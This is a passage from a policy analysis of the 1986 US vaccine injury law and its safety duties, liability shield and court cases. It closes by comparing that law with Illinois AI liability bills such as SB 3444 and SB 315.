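Senators Rand Paul and Mike Lee went further in February 2026 with the *End the Vaccine Carveout Act*, which would repeal the shield. Paul's office argues that makers of other medical products get no such protection. Public health experts warn that repeal could sharply reduce the supply of vaccines, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mike Lee and Rand Paul aim to repeal vaccine maker liability shield* (2026). KFF Health News' *Kennedy’s Anti-Vaccine Strategy Risks Forcing Shots Off Market, Manufacturers Warn* reports a similar warning from manufacturers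 about Kennedy's plans. Manufacturers have an interest in keeping the shield, but the withdrawals of 1984 make their warning hard to dismiss, at least for vaccines that earn little. The bill went to the Senate health committee, and the shield remains in force.

In October 2026, HHS announced a clinic for vaccine injuries at the National Institutes of Health, a new monitoring system, and payments to doctors who report suspected injuries (Alvarado 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). These measures don't change who can claim or sue, but the resulting reports could become evidence in the dispute over the Vaccine Injury Table. Paying doctors to report suspected injuries will probably increase the number of reports, whether or not vaccines are causing more harm.

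## Safety duties in the 1986 act and which were carried out

The 1986 act has required doctors to report certain vaccine injuries since 1988, long before HHS offered to pay them for doing so. Of the act's safety rules, only the one on batch records applies solely to vaccine manufacturers. The table lists the main duties in the act, whose original text is an appendix to the Institute of Medicine's *Priorities for the National Vaccine Plan* (2010).

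| Duty | Who owes it, and to whom | Consequence of default | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record vaccinations and report injuries | Doctors and clinics to HHS; makers must also report injuries | No penalty specified | National reporting system running since 1990 |
| Give families written information | HHS and doctors to families | Anyone can sue HHS; no penalty specified for doctors | Still in force, in a shorter form |
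| Keep batch records and report hazards | Makers to HHS | Fines or prison for hiding or falsifying them | Still in force |
| Recall dangerous batches | HHS to the public; makers must obey | Makers owe up to $100,000 a day | Still in force |
| Commission independent studies of vaccine injuries | HHS to Congress | None specified | Completed late |
| Run a National Vaccine Program with a yearly plan | HHS to Congress | None specified | First plan came seven years late |
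| Promote safer vaccines and report on progress | HHS to Congress | Anyone can sue HHS | Task force ended in 1998; HHS could find no reports |

### What the makers must do

A maker must keep a history of how it produced each batch, including any significant problems. If one of its safety tests suggests that a batch could seriously endanger the public, the maker must send HHS the results within 24 hours. A responsible company official must certify that the report is complete and true. The maker must also keep records of where each batch went and show them to HHS on request.

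The penalties apply only to people who intentionally destroy, alter, falsify or conceal a batch history or hazard report. They face either a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per occurrence or criminal punishment of a $50,000 fine, up to a year in prison, or both. The company and whoever gave the order are also liable. The penalties don't cover poor record-keeping, and the act doesn't say which tests a manufacturer must run, so both matters depend on the FDA's licensing rules.

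The civil penalty is also small for a company, so the threat of prison is probably the stronger deterrent. In 1988, Lederle received roughly $500,000 after the new tax for every 100,000 doses of DTP, five times the maximum penalty for one falsified record.

If HHS finds that a batch is an imminent or substantial hazard, it must order a recall immediately. The daily penalty for disobeying rises with inflation. The act also told HHS to review the makers' existing warnings to doctors within a year, and to have the makers rewrite any that were inadequate. Makers had to keep honest records and follow orders, but the act did not require any of them to develop a safer vaccine. It made the health secretary responsible for promoting safer vaccines.

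### Conditions for keeping the shield

The shield gives makers a further reason to follow federal rules. It bars claims over unavoidable side effects only if the maker prepared the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. Courts presume that the warnings were proper if the maker complied with federal drug law. Protection from punitive damages depends on the same compliance, under *§ 300aa–23* of the U.S. Code.

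A maker loses both the presumption and the protection from punitive damages if it committed fraud or wrongfully withheld information from HHS while seeking approval for the vaccine. The same applies if it intentionally withheld information about safety or effectiveness after approval. Other illegal activity related to vaccine safety can also expose it to punitive damages if that activity is connected to the injury in the lawsuit.

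Even when a maker has committed fraud, the victim must still apply to the compensation program first and then show in court that the maker is liable under state law. If the maker was careless but honest, the victim can overcome the presumption about warnings only with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

Concealment is also hard to discover through the program. The family has no right to demand the maker's files, although the special master can order someone to produce documents. A family that suspects a cover-up may have to leave the program and sue to find out.

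The act also allows the compensation fund, after paying a victim, to sue the vaccine maker for up to the amount it paid. The 1976 swine flu law gave the government a similar right to recover from negligent makers. But the fund takes over only the victim's rights, so it can't recover money for unavoidable side effects.

None of the conditions concerns the government's performance, so vaccine makers keep their protection even if HHS neglects its duty to promote safer vaccines. However, under the act as passed in 1986, if a court found any provision unconstitutional, all of the vaccine provisions would become void, including the shield.

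### Injury reports and VAERS

Before the act, the FDA collected injury reports from manufacturers, pharmacists and doctors, while the CDC collected them from parents whose children had received federally funded vaccines. Most of this reporting was voluntary. Section 300aa–25 of the U.S. Code now requires doctors and manufacturers to report any injury on the Vaccine Injury Table that begins within seven days of vaccination, or within any longer period the table sets. They must also report reactions that the package insert lists as reasons to avoid the vaccine. Doctors must record the manufacturer and batch number of each dose so that HHS can trace a cluster of injuries to a particular batch.

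In 1990 the FDA and CDC replaced their separate systems with the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Anyone can file a report, and the public can read the reports with names and other identifying details removed. The act's reporting section sets no penalty for a doctor who fails to report, and many reactions go unreported.

VAERS is still useful because very rare side effects often go unnoticed before a vaccine is in wide use (Ellenberg and Chen, *The Complicated Task of Monitoring Vaccine Safety*). In 1999, about 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage in babies led the CDC to suspend its recommendation of a new rotavirus vaccine, and the maker withdrew the vaccine three months later. VAERS also picked up a problem with a vaccine outside the 1986 program. In April 2021, regulators paused the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six reports of unusual blood clots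 among nearly seven million recipients.

VAERS can raise a suspicion but usually can't confirm it, because it doesn't count how often people who haven't had the vaccine get the same illness. In 1996 it received almost twice as many reports as there were reported cases of all vaccine-preventable diseases. Many of the reported illnesses were coincidental, and the diseases were rare because most children had been vaccinated, so the comparison doesn't show that the vaccines did more harm than the diseases. The CDC tests suspicions with a separate system, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which compares illness rates in health plans' medical records. The act did not specifically require such a system.

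### What parents learn before a shot

The act gave HHS one year to write information sheets that doctors must give parents before vaccinating a child. The original law required the sheets to cover ten kinds of information, including early warning signs of a serious reaction, how to monitor a child for one, and how to report it. HHS had to hold a public hearing and issue the sheets as formal regulations.

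In 1993 Congress cut the list to four items: the vaccine's benefits, its risks, the existence of the compensation program, and anything else the secretary considers relevant. It also dropped the hearing and the formal rulemaking, and extended the duty to adult patients. Parents are more likely to read a short sheet, and HHS can revise it faster. But the law no longer requires the sheet to list the symptoms parents should watch for at home.

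### The Institute of Medicine's studies

Congress wanted someone outside the vaccine program to examine the evidence on injuries. It told HHS to ask the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government on health, to study whether pertussis vaccine caused any of 11 conditions, including autism and infantile spasms, and whether rubella vaccine caused a nerve disorder. HHS had to pay the institute's costs and find another nonprofit group if the institute declined. The report was due within 32 months, and HHS then had to revise the injury table for pertussis vaccine.

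An 11-member committee worked on the study for 20 months and published it on July 3, 1991, according to *The Ricochet of Magic Bullets*, a summary of its findings. The report was about ten months late, counting from December 1987, when the act's safety provisions took effect. The committee found too little evidence to say whether pertussis vaccine caused permanent brain damage.

Congress had also asked for a study of the other childhood vaccines, and the NIH commissioned it after the first was finished, according to a contract summary on Grantome, a database of research grants. The Institute of Medicine published that study in 1994. For about two-thirds of the possible injuries it examined, the evidence was too weak to confirm that a vaccine caused the injury or to rule it out.

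The institute's later review of more than 1,000 research articles reached firmer conclusions. It found convincing evidence that certain vaccines can cause 14 health problems, including seizures, brain inflammation and fainting, although all are rare. The evidence for four other problems was suggestive but less clear, according to Infection Control Today's *Few Health Problems are Caused by Vaccines, IOM Report Says* (2011).

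### A national plan and a task force

The act gave the director of the National Vaccine Program the broader job of coordinating research, testing, licensing, supply and safety monitoring across several agencies. The director had to write the first plan by January 1, 1987, less than seven weeks after Reagan signed the act, and revise it every year. HHS published the first plan in 1994. Congress authorized up to $22 million for the program for 1987, rising to $34 million for 1991, but an authorization only allows Congress to provide the money later.

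The act's "mandate for safer childhood vaccines" was its most direct replacement for the pressure of lawsuits. It required the secretary to promote vaccines with fewer and less serious side effects than those on the market in December 1987, and to use every available power, from licensing to recalls, to reduce the risk of reactions. The secretary also had to report to two congressional committees within two years and "periodically" after that, with each report covering the previous two years.

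Congress added the task force on December 19, 1989, three days before the first report was due. Under *§ 300aa–27* of the U.S. Code, its members are the NIH director, who chairs it, the CDC director, and the head of the FDA. The task force must recommend ways to carry out the mandate, but the section gives it no budget or deadline.

HHS set up the task force in 1990, and the task force had written its report by January 1996. The National Vaccine Advisory Committee, which the 1986 act had created, urged the secretary to approve the report quickly and give each agency specific tasks and dates (NVAC 1996). The task force's final report did not come out until January 1998. It recommended studying the public's concerns about vaccines, looking for biological signs that could identify people at risk of a reaction, and improving the monitoring of injuries.

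The report also acknowledged that developing a new vaccine cost about $200 million, so a company would replace a working one only if people had serious concerns about its side effects. The task force wanted the government to support research and work more closely with industry, but it had no money to do either.

The task force's last recommendation was that a group of officials from several agencies take over responsibility for vaccine safety. HHS ended the task force in 1998. It is debatable whether this broke the law, because the act tells the secretary to establish a task force but doesn't say how long it must last. The separate duty to report to Congress did not end with the task force.

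### The missing reports

In August 2017 the Informed Consent Action Network (ICAN), a group critical of vaccines, asked HHS for every report it had sent Congress under the mandate. HHS failed to answer, and in April 2018 the group sued, represented by Aaron Siri and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. In June HHS replied that it had searched and found no such reports. The two sides then agreed to end the case, and a judge signed the agreement on July 9.

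ICAN's *US District Court Judge signs order granting Plaintiff, Informed Consent Action Network* (2018), a press release, claimed that HHS had admitted it never sent any reports. HHS had said only that it couldn't find any. HHS may have sent an early report and lost the copy, but if it had reported regularly for 30 years, it would surely have found at least one copy.

The group was also wrong to conclude that HHS had abandoned vaccine safety. PolitiFact's fact-check *No, Health and Human Services didn't say it failed to monitor vaccine safety* (O'Rourke, 2019) listed the FDA and CDC's ongoing monitoring. Dorit Reiss, a law professor who studies vaccine policy, told O'Rourke that this work was extensive, but wrote elsewhere that HHS should have sent Congress the reports. Without them, Congress had no regular account of whether HHS was making vaccines safer, which was the purpose of the mandate.

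In a separate lawsuit, the Informed Consent Action Network's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2018) challenged the NIH's response to a request for the task force's recommendations. The 1998 report contains those recommendations.

### The task force since 2025

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 300aa–31*, anyone can sue the secretary for neglecting a duty under the act after giving 60 days' notice, and a successful plaintiff can recover legal costs. Ray Flores, a father in Nevada, used this right in 2025 to demand a new task force and the missing reports. Flores's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) also linked vaccines to autism, but he did not need that argument because the secretary owed the reports whether or not vaccines were dangerous.

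Kennedy, who had helped bring the 2018 lawsuit, was secretary by then. Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group he founded, backed the case against him. HHS revived the task force on August 14, 2025, less than three months after Flores sued, but its announcement did not mention the lawsuit. Axios' *HHS revives childhood vaccine safety panel RFK-backed antivax group sought* (2025) suggested that the move could lead to changes in the childhood vaccine schedule.

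HHS promised to send Congress a first report within two years, by August 2027, and updates every two years after that. Fierce Pharma's *HHS revives '90s task force designed to improve safety of childhood vaccines* noted that HHS had not said how it would improve on existing monitoring. In March 2026, Siri sent Kennedy and two task force members a list of proposed reforms on ICAN's behalf, according to *HHS Reinstated Vaccine Safety Task Force After CHD Sued the Agency*.

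The new childhood immunization schedule of January 2026 is the biggest change in federal vaccine policy since the task force was revived, but it did not come through the task force. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* traces it to a presidential memorandum and an assessment by FDA and other HHS officials. The task force must consult the advisory commission on childhood vaccines, which lost half its members the same month.

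### Why some duties lasted

The FDA and CDC use VAERS in their daily work, so they have their own reasons to keep it running, even though the act doesn't punish doctors who fail to report. The Institute of Medicine's studies were one-time tasks, but Congress had named who should do them, arranged payment and set a deadline. HHS also needed the pertussis study before it could revise the injury table.

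The act named who was responsible for the safety reports to Congress, but it set a firm deadline only for the first. Elsewhere in the act, Congress asked for a report on vaccine supply by June 30 of every second year, so it could easily have set fixed dates for the safety reports too. Lack of money is a weak excuse for the missing reports, since in December 2008 HHS produced a comprehensive review of federal vaccine safety programs that contained much of what a report would have needed. The two congressional committees could have demanded the reports, but there is little sign that they did.

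The right to sue covers the safety reports but not the Institute of Medicine's studies, which Congress put in another part of the act. Yet HHS completed the studies and apparently neglected the reports. Parents who trusted vaccines had little reason to sue over a missing report, so enforcement fell to people who already believed vaccines were dangerous.

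## Whether the shield weakened vaccine safety

In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that people injured by a vaccine in the 1986 program can't sue the manufacturer for failing to design a safer one. The majority reasoned partly that the act had made the government responsible for improving vaccines, although HHS had ended its task force on safer vaccines 13 years before the ruling. The two dissenters warned that manufacturers would have little reason to improve vaccines they were already selling.

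### The Bruesewitz case

Hannah Bruesewitz received a dose of Lederle's DTP vaccine in April 1992, when she was about six months old. She began having seizures within 24 hours and had more than 100 over the next month. As a teenager she still had a seizure disorder and developmental delay. Her parents applied to the compensation program in 1995, the year HHS stopped presuming that DTP caused lasting seizure disorders. The program rejected their claim but paid $126,800 in legal fees and costs. In 2005 they sued Wyeth, which had bought Lederle, arguing that the vaccine's design was defective.

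The case depended on one sentence in the act, which protects a maker if an injury came from "side effects that were unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and carried proper directions and warnings. The parents argued that this required the maker to show that no practical alternative design would have prevented the injury. Wyeth argued that it covered every side effect of a properly made and labeled vaccine.

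Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, agreed with Wyeth. He reasoned that a maker can avoid any side effect by selling a different vaccine without the harmful ingredient, so "unavoidable" would mean nothing if juries could consider other designs. Product liability law covers defects in manufacture, warnings and design, but the sentence mentions only the first two. The FDA had more than 90 regulations on how to make a vaccine and none on how to choose between designs, so jurors would have had little to guide them. Scalia also doubted that Congress could have brought makers back into the market by taxing their vaccines while still allowing design suits.

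The argument about the word "unavoidable" is weaker than the others. Scalia conceded that his reading made 13 words of the sentence unnecessary. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in her dissent that removing the harmful ingredient often leaves a vaccine that doesn't work, so some side effects are unavoidable.

Justice Stephen Breyer joined the majority but thought the statute's wording left the question close. He gave more weight to the views of HHS and 22 medical and public health organizations, which supported Wyeth's reading. He also noted that almost everyone who wins an award from the program accepts it. Most suits over a vaccine's design would therefore come from people whose claims the program had rejected, often because its experts did not think a vaccine had caused the injury.

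### What the parents thought they had agreed to

The National Vaccine Information Center, whose founders had worked with Congress on the 1986 act, called the ruling a "betrayal" in a statement published by Pharmaceutical Processing World. Its president, Barbara Loe Fisher, said the parents would have opposed any limit on lawsuits if they had known how the Court would interpret the act.

The group has long criticized vaccines, but some evidence supports its account of the deal. In 1987 Lederle's president, Robert Johnson, asked Congress to amend the act so that makers would not face suits over the design of vaccines that regulators had approved. He would have had less reason to ask if he had thought the act already barred those suits. That same year, the House committee that had handled the act wrote that it had rejected such an amendment in 1986, and that courts should decide whether a vaccine's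 risks were unavoidable.

But the same committee's 1986 report had said that people who couldn't prove faulty manufacture or warnings should seek money from the compensation program, "not the tort system." Congress seems to have left the question open. Lower courts disagreed about it until 2011, so vaccine makers didn't know for more than 20 years whether they could be sued over their designs. The main changes to childhood vaccines came during those years, so those changes are an imperfect test of how complete protection from design suits affects safety.

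### Who would press for safer designs

Sotomayor argued that the ruling left nobody responsible for making sure vaccines kept up with science. The FDA reviews only the designs that makers submit. It can revoke a vaccine's license because the vaccine is unsafe, but not because a better design is possible. The CDC compares vaccines already on sale, but it doesn't license them. Most routine childhood vaccines have only one or two makers, so competition encourages improvements less than it does in other markets.

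Scalia replied that the act provided other ways to improve designs. He listed the health secretary's duty to promote safer vaccines, the National Vaccine Program, injury reporting, and safety monitoring through health plans. This list made the act look stronger than it was, because HHS had apparently neglected its reports to Congress and the act did not require the health-plan monitoring.

The two sides also disagreed about how design-defect suits would affect the vaccine supply. Wyeth warned of a "crushing wave" of lawsuits from some 5,000 families with pending autism claims. Sotomayor answered that the special masters had rejected every autism claim they had decided, and that decades of design-defect suits over prescription drugs had not caused shortages. But many drugs earn far more than childhood vaccines did in the 1980s, so their makers can better afford to be sued.

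### The whooping cough vaccine

Work on a safer whooping cough vaccine began in Japan, more than a decade before the US shield took effect. Two infants died after DTP shots there in the winter of 1974–75. Japan suspended whooping cough vaccination for a time, and the disease came back. Japanese government scientists developed an acellular vaccine, which contains a few purified proteins instead of whole killed bacteria, and Japan adopted it in 1981.

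In the United States, the push for acellular vaccines came mainly from public health agencies. The NIH paid for large trials in Europe to test how well the vaccines worked. The FDA approved the first one in December 1991, but only for the fourth and fifth doses, and did not approve one for infants until 1996. The next year the CDC's outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, recommended acellular vaccine for all five doses. Wyeth stopped making the old vaccine in 1998.

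Lederle sold the first acellular vaccine approved in the United States, using a component from the Japanese company Takeda. The shield therefore did not stop the company from adopting a safer design. But the lawsuits and bad publicity of the early 1980s had already given Lederle a strong reason to look for one, so public agencies don't deserve all the credit.

In *Entrusting Foxes with the Hen House*, Cheffers (2020) blames the act's incentives for injuring Andrew Clements, who began having seizures hours after a DTP shot in August 1992. This claim is hard to accept, even if the vaccine caused the seizures, because the old DTP vaccine had been on sale since 1948 and the FDA had not yet approved an acellular one for a child getting his third dose.

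The acellular vaccine causes fewer fevers and less swelling than the older whole-cell vaccine, but its protection fades sooner, and researchers have linked this to the return of whooping cough. A jury in a design-defect case would see the child injured by the old vaccine, but not the children who might catch the disease because the new vaccine's protection fades sooner. This supports Scalia's view that experts should choose between designs, provided that the experts actually review them.

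### The polio and rotavirus vaccines

Oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which paralyzed about eight to ten Americans a year. After 1979, the vaccine caused nearly all the polio caught in the United States. The injected vaccine uses killed virus and can't cause the disease. Dutch scientists developed a stronger injected vaccine in the late 1970s, and the FDA approved a stronger version in 1987.

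The CDC's advisers still preferred the oral vaccine, which was easier to give and could spread protection to unvaccinated people. In 1996, after a campaign by parents of children paralyzed by the oral vaccine, the advisers recommended that children get two injected doses before the oral ones. From 2000 they recommended only injections. Lederle, the only US supplier of the oral vaccine, lost that business.

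Lawsuits had not caused this change. The 1974 ruling against Wyeth over the oral vaccine concerned warnings, so it gave makers a reason to warn parents but not to switch vaccines. A maker that stopped selling the oral vaccine while the government still recommended it would have given up most of the market.

Wyeth's rotavirus vaccine shows how quickly public agencies could act. It had originated at the NIH and went on sale in 1998. In trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed a bowel blockage, too few to show that the vaccine was responsible. The next year, the CDC acted on VAERS reports of the same problem, and Wyeth withdrew the vaccine. Merck and GlaxoSmithKline were already working on other rotavirus vaccines. Each enrolled more than 60,000 infants in a trial to check for bowel blockages before the FDA approved its vaccine.

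In all three cases, a public agency or its advisers took the decisive step, which supports the majority's view more than Sotomayor's. But officials knew about these problems or could detect them. Nobody can count the improvements that manufacturers could have made but didn't because no agency asked for them.

### Did makers test fewer new vaccines?

The economist Amy Finkelstein, in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), found that companies tested more new vaccines after the shield, though they might have tested fewer if it had made them complacent. She studied three policies that made vaccines more profitable: the 1986 compensation program, a 1991 CDC recommendation that all infants get hepatitis B vaccine, and Medicare's 1993 decision to pay for flu shots. She compared vaccines for the affected diseases with vaccines for 26 other diseases from 1983 to 1999, allowing for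 lasting differences between diseases and for trends common to all of them.

The policies were associated with an increase of 1.2 to 1.3 new clinical trials per year for each affected disease or group of diseases, from a baseline of about 0.5. After seven years, the number of newly approved vaccines also rose. Finkelstein found no clear increase in animal testing or patents, which suggests that companies were mostly developing ideas they already had.

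Her main estimate combines all three policies, two of which increased demand for vaccines instead of reducing liability. The averages below, calculated from her yearly counts, give a rough picture of the vaccines covered by the 1986 act.

| Vaccine | New trials per year, 1983–1986 | New trials per year, 1987–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Whooping cough | 0.50 | 2.85 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus | 0.25 | 2.08 |
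| Polio | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Average of the 26 other diseases | 0.09 | 0.35 |

Nearly all of the increase was in the DTP group. Finkelstein generally counted a trial of a combined vaccine once for each disease group, so many of the diphtheria and tetanus trials are probably the whooping cough trials counted again. Trials of polio and measles vaccines increased no faster than trials for the other 26 diseases.

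The shield may have encouraged the whooping cough trials, which rose from none in 1987 to five in 1988, the year the compensation program opened. But by then companies also had the Japanese acellular vaccine to build on. Finkelstein got similar results when she compared the affected vaccines only with others that had good technical prospects, but that comparison still doesn't account for a breakthrough in one particular vaccine.

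Finkelstein's study is good evidence that vaccine development did not collapse under the shield. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a company may test a new vaccine to make it more effective or to take sales from a rival, rather than to make it safer. She thought most of the research prompted by the 1986 program was probably wasteful, since three of the four groups of diseases already had very good vaccines.

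### The aircraft experiment

The closest test of removing a manufacturer's liability in another industry comes from small aircraft. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over planes more than 18 years old with fewer than 20 seats. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this cutoff to study how losing the right to sue affected accidents.

In their 2008 working paper, *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok followed a sample of 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003. They compared older planes with newer ones before and after the law, allowing for each plane's age and model. A plane's chance of an accident fell by about 11% once its maker was no longer liable. They found a similar drop when they looked only at planes that turned 18 after the law passed. When they treated the law as if it had passed in 1987, they found no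 such drop. The published estimate was 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*.

Pilots and owners seem to have become more careful because they could no longer expect compensation from the maker. They retired more old planes and flew much less at night. To study pilots' habits, Helland and Tabarrok looked at accidents caused only by weather, which careless pilots should be no more likely than others to have. They found that pilots of planes whose makers were shielded from liability were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

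Little of this applies to vaccines, because a baby can't take precautions against a side effect the way a pilot can avoid flying at night. Parents could avoid the risk only by refusing the vaccine, which would expose their child and others to disease. The 1986 program also compensates families, so it doesn't leave them with the whole loss as the aircraft law did.

The study also does not show how makers respond to a shield. It covers planes built at least 18 years earlier, whose designs the makers could no longer easily change. This made it easier to isolate the pilots' behavior, but it leaves out the effect on makers that worried Sotomayor. Aircraft makers also remain liable for a new plane's first 18 years, so they still have good reason to design it safely, whereas the vaccine shield applies from the first dose.

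### What remains when lawsuits go

Vaccines are unusual because public bodies do much of what lawsuits do for other products. The FDA requires trials before a vaccine goes on sale, and the government looks for injuries afterwards. Federal agencies also approve aircraft and investigate crashes, but public bodies go further with vaccines by recommending particular ones for nearly every child.

Finkelstein describes the government's recommended schedule as the main influence on demand for vaccines, and notes that the government buys at least half of all childhood doses. She estimates that the 1991 recommendation for hepatitis B vaccine raised expected sales by $518 million a year. A maker that could lose that much has a strong reason to avoid selling a harmful vaccine, even if nobody can sue over its design.

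This incentive works only if makers lose a recommendation when their vaccine is harmful and keep it when the vaccine is good. Events since 2025 have made that less certain. In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 of the CDC's outside vaccine advisers and appointed new ones, including several vaccine critics. In August the White House fired the CDC's director, Susan Monarez. She said Kennedy had wanted her to approve the new advisers' recommendations in advance, which he denied. In December the advisers voted to stop recommending that every baby get a hepatitis B shot at birth.

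The CDC's January 2026 schedule, since suspended, also ended the general recommendation for rotavirus vaccine. In 1999 the CDC had acted on a cluster of injuries, but in 2026 it had no comparable new evidence of harm. If a maker can lose its market for political reasons, regardless of its vaccine's safety record, it gains less by investing in safety. It may also leave the market, which the shield was supposed to prevent.

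Other groups can replace some of what the CDC did. The American Academy of Pediatrics publishes its own vaccine schedule, which many states now follow, and foreign regulators monitor many of the same products. But neither can license a vaccine or order a recall in the United States.

The shield applies no matter how well the agencies do their jobs, so Sotomayor's warning could come true. She expected the problem to be the agencies' limited powers, though, not a change in who ran them. Allowing all lawsuits over vaccine design again would put some pressure back on vaccine makers, but it could bring back the supply problems of 1984, and juries would still need reliable data on injuries.

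Congress could instead allow suits only when a maker kept selling a vaccine after the FDA had approved a safer one for the same patients. Scalia mentioned a similar standard that the act could have set but didn't. The rule would not have helped Hannah Bruesewitz, because the FDA had not yet approved an acellular vaccine for infants in 1992. It could have helped infants injured by the old vaccine between 1996, when the FDA gave that approval, and 1998, when Wyeth stopped making the old vaccine. Makers would have a reason to switch to a safer vaccine, but only if the FDA approved it.

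## AI bills that offer liability protection in return for safety duties

In February 2026 Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, introduced SB 3444, a bill to protect the largest AI developers from lawsuits over catastrophes if they published safety documents. Unlike the nuclear and vaccine laws, the bill provided no money for victims. It stalled that spring, and two similar bills from 2025, the federal RISE Act and California's SB 813, have not become law either. Members of Congress and state legislators have also proposed several bills that would make AI developers easier to sue.

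### Which harms SB 3444 covered

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have protected any company that had trained a frontier model, which it defined as a model that took more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than $100 million of computing, to train. *Wired* expected the definition to cover OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026).

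These developers would not have been liable for "critical harm," meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model also had to have either helped someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or acted with no meaningful human intervention and done something that would be a crime if a person did it. If engineers relied on a model's faulty calculations and their bridge collapsed, killing 150 people, the shield would probably not have applied, because people had made decisions along the way. Quartz (2026) listed developing one of these weapons as a separate kind of critical harm, but under the bill's text it counted only if the resulting harm met one of the thresholds.

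The threshold could have made a larger accident cheaper for the developer. A developer that carelessly caused $900 million of property damage could have owed all of it, but at $1 billion it would have owed nothing. Suppose a shutdown system would limit a $3 billion accident to $800 million. Under ordinary liability, the system would save the developer $2.2 billion if the accident happened. Under SB 3444, the developer would owe $800 million with the system and nothing without it. In court, the developer would have wanted to prove that the damage reached $1 billion, and the victims would have wanted to prove that it didn't. Developers have other reasons to contain a disaster, such as their reputation, but a $1 billion cap would have avoided this problem. Like the nuclear cap, it would have stopped the developer's bill from growing without reducing it to zero.

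The shield did not apply if the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill didn't define recklessness, but in law it usually means ignoring a serious known risk. A developer that should have known about the risk but didn't would have kept its protection. This could discourage developers from looking for dangers when they weren't obliged to, because anything they found might later help prove recklessness.

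### What developers had to do

To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety and security protocol and follow it until it released the model. The protocol had to summarize:

- how the developer tests for critical harms
- what level of risk would lead it to act, and what it might do
- how it reduces the risks and checks that its measures work
- whether and how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects its models from theft and tampering
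- how it monitors models after release
- how it decides that a model needs a new assessment

The bill set no minimum standard for any of these. A developer could have satisfied the item on outside assessors by stating that it used none. The bill also required developers to follow the protocol only "prior to the release," so a developer that promised to monitor its model and then stopped might have kept the shield.

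When it released the model, the developer also had to publish a transparency report summarizing its assessment results and what it had done about the risks. It could redact both documents to protect trade secrets or the model's security. It did not have to publish either one if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks from a model it had already evaluated. No agency had to check whether the documents were accurate or the tests were adequate.

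A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify in other ways. It could agree to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice, or it could comply with another state's similar safety rules. It could also let a US federal agency evaluate its models and publish information about the results. The models did not have to pass the evaluation, but a developer that ignored a serious warning might have found it hard to deny that it was reckless.

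These alternatives contained an apparent drafting error. A developer that used the European or federal route was "deemed to have complied" with the whole subsection that created the shield, including its exception for intent and recklessness. A reckless developer could therefore have argued that it was still protected. A court would probably have rejected this reading, since the exception appears separately in the bill's synopsis.

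The bill required developers to certify any federal agreement to the state attorney general and made it a violation to lie in the certification. But it set no penalty for lying and didn't expressly remove the shield from a developer that lied. The 1986 vaccine act is stricter because a maker that withholds safety information from regulators loses part of its protection and can face fines.

### OpenAI's support and the objections

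OpenAI supported the bill. According to PPC Land, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified that inconsistent state rules could cause friction without doing much for safety, and that state laws work best when they help bring about a consistent federal system. OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

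Niedermeyer's argument supports uniform safety rules, but not immunity for developers from suits over catastrophes. Illinois could have accepted European or federal safety standards and left liability unchanged. In these statements OpenAI did not say that, without the shield, it would leave Illinois or stop releasing models, so the bill was not a response to an exit threat like General Electric's in 1957.

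Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish a safety and child protection plan and made them liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. So Anthropic was willing to accept more liability for harm to children, although it may also have seen an advantage in opposing a rival's bill.

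Two law professors told Munis that the bill required too little of developers. Anat Lior of Drexel University said the law usually holds firms responsible for very dangerous activities regardless of their state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University said developers would get nearly complete protection from liability for extreme events in return for a very weak requirement. Weil has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would increase developers' liability, so he already had a position on the issue. But the bill's text supports his description, since developers had to publish documents whose contents they largely chose.

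The Secure AI project, an advocacy group that opposed the bill, said that 90% of the Illinois residents it polled were against exempting AI companies from liability. The question, as the group described it, asked about an exemption without mentioning the safety duties. The poll therefore shows that a shield is unpopular, but not what people would think of one with strong conditions.

Cunningham wrote in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. The Senate had extended the committee deadline three times by mid-May, and on May 22 it sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

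Illinois adopted safety duties without the shield in another bill, SB 315, which had become law by July. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). From 2028, they must also have an outside audit every year, a requirement that McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes as the first of its kind.

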